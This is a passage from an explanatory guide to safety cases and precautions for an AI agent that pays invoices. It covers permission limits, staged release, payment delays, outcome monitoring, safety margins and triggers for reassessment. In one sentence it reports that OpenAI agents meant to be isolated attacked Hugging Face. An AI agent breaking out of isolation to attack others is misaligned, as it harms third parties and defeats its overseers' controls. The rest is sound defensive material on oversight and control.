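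Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection to much of the existing work on safety cases for advanced AI. They argue that the case for a system is too often that its developer could not find anything wrong with it just before release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

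A discovery-driven case avoids part of this criticism because it includes controls and evidence from after the release. It would still be weak if the controls were an afterthought and most of the argument rested on tests that found little. Developers also have less control over design than aircraft engineers do, since nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. But they choose the training data, tools and permissions, and a company that buys a model still chooses its tools and permissions. Those choices can limit harm from hazards that no test has revealed.

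### Precautions that need no named hazard

Limiting permissions is usually the simplest precaution. The invoice company could let the agent pay only accounts it has paid before, and send every new account to a colleague. This would stop most forged invoices and many frauds that nobody has thought of, because a thief generally needs the money to reach a new account. It would not stop a double payment to a genuine supplier, though the weekly cap limits that loss. Neither measure prevents the agent from leaking a price list, so the company should also ask whether the agent needs to see other suppliers' prices or send emails at all.

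Limits can fail too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another. Ziosi and colleagues note that very little evidence exists on how well many AI controls work in practice. A payment cap that the bank enforces is easier to trust than an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the cap doesn't depend on how the agent interprets it and the company can test it by attempting one payment above the cap.

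In a **staged release**, a system starts with few users or little authority and gains more if nothing goes wrong. For example, the European Commission describes opening a model to vetted users first and expanding access in light of monitoring. A small stage limits the harm but also reveals less. If a hazard affects 1 invoice in 500, a first stage of 50 invoices has only a 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5% chance of including an affected invoice. With 500 invoices, the chance is 63%. A stage must also last long enough to include hazards that appear only at certain times of year, such as December.

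**Reversible actions** give people time to correct a mistake whose cause they did not foresee. The company could hold each payment for 48 hours so that anyone in the finance team can cancel it. In the earlier example, the agent paid one forged invoice a year on average, and the bank recovered half of the payments. If the delay let the company stop or recover 80% of them, it would expect to lose one payment every five years instead of one every two. The company could also save a copy of the agent's notes every evening. If someone finds a false account number in the notes three weeks after it appeared, staff can restore an earlier copy, although any payments already made to that account may be lost.

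A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, so the company also needs **monitoring**. To catch unnamed hazards, it should watch for harmful results instead of particular causes. Suppose it had ordered goods for 4,500 euros over the year, and the supplier sent a provisional invoice for 4,200 euros and a corrected one for 4,000. If the company paid both, an alarm that compares total payments with total orders would go off at 8,200 euros, even if nobody there had heard of provisional invoices. A similar alarm for the bank balance could protect the wages. Neither alarm would reveal slow harm to small suppliers, so the company would do better to ask them about it.

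The Code's examples of monitoring include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and regular conversations with those affected. It requires developers to give independent evaluators access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already accepted as safe. These evaluators can then look for hazards that the safeguards currently hide.

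### Leaving a margin for what the search missed

Developers who sign the Code must leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model might improve after the assessment, that tests may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and that somebody might get around the safeguards. The European Commission also mentions how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which is particularly useful here because it shows how much earlier searches missed.

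The invoice company could use its own record to calculate a rough margin for unlisted hazards. Suppose that hazards already in the register caused 60% of the agent's losses over the past two years, and unlisted hazards caused the other 40%. If the company now expects to lose 6,000 euros a year from listed hazards, it could plan for total losses of 6,000 / 0.6 = 10,000 euros a year. The extra 4,000 euros is an estimate for the residual category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed.

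Two years of losses are a small sample, and one large loss would change the ratio greatly. The calculation is also useless for harm that the company could not survive. For such harm, the company needs a cap or some other barrier, because money in reserve would not be enough.

### Triggers for looking again

These precautions were chosen for a particular agent in a particular setting. Under the Code, developers must state the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of these conditions arises, or something else seriously undermines those reasons, they must update their assessment. The company could adapt the Code's examples as follows.

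| Ground for a new assessment | Trigger for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer named in advance has arisen | More than 1 invoice in 20 comes from abroad |
| The model's abilities or tools have changed | The company installs a new version or raises the payment limit |
| People use the system differently | The agent starts sending reminders to customers who owe money |
| A serious incident or near miss has occurred, with this model or a similar one | A colleague cancels a wrong payment during the 48-hour delay |
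| New evidence casts doubt on the earlier tests | Testers find that the agent trusts real suppliers more than invented ones |

Near misses are valuable because the company learns about a hazard without losing money. They are also easy to ignore, since the payment was never sent and nobody has a loss to explain. The company should therefore record who cancelled each payment and why.

If a developer plans a significant change to a model on the market, the Code requires the new assessment before the change reaches customers. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. A fixed deadline helps catch changes that would not otherwise trigger an update.

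The invoice company may not know when something has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI application often relies on a model that another company can update without notice. The invoice company could ask its supplier to keep the version fixed. If that is impossible, it could give the agent the same 50 saved invoices every Monday, in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone, and compare the answers with the previous week's. If several answers change at once, staff should release all payments themselves until they know why.
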